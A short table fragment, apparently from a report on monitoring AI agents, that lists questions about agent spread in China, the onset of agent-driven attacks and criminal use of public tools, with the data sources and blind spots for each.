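| Which agents spread in China? | Chinese marketplaces and code hosts | Private and hosted use, as elsewhere |
| When do attacks by agents begin? | Decoys | Attacks on chosen targets; which harness the attacker used |
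| Which public tools have criminals used? | Misuse reports from providers and security companies | Unnoticed cases, late reports and attackers who run their own models |
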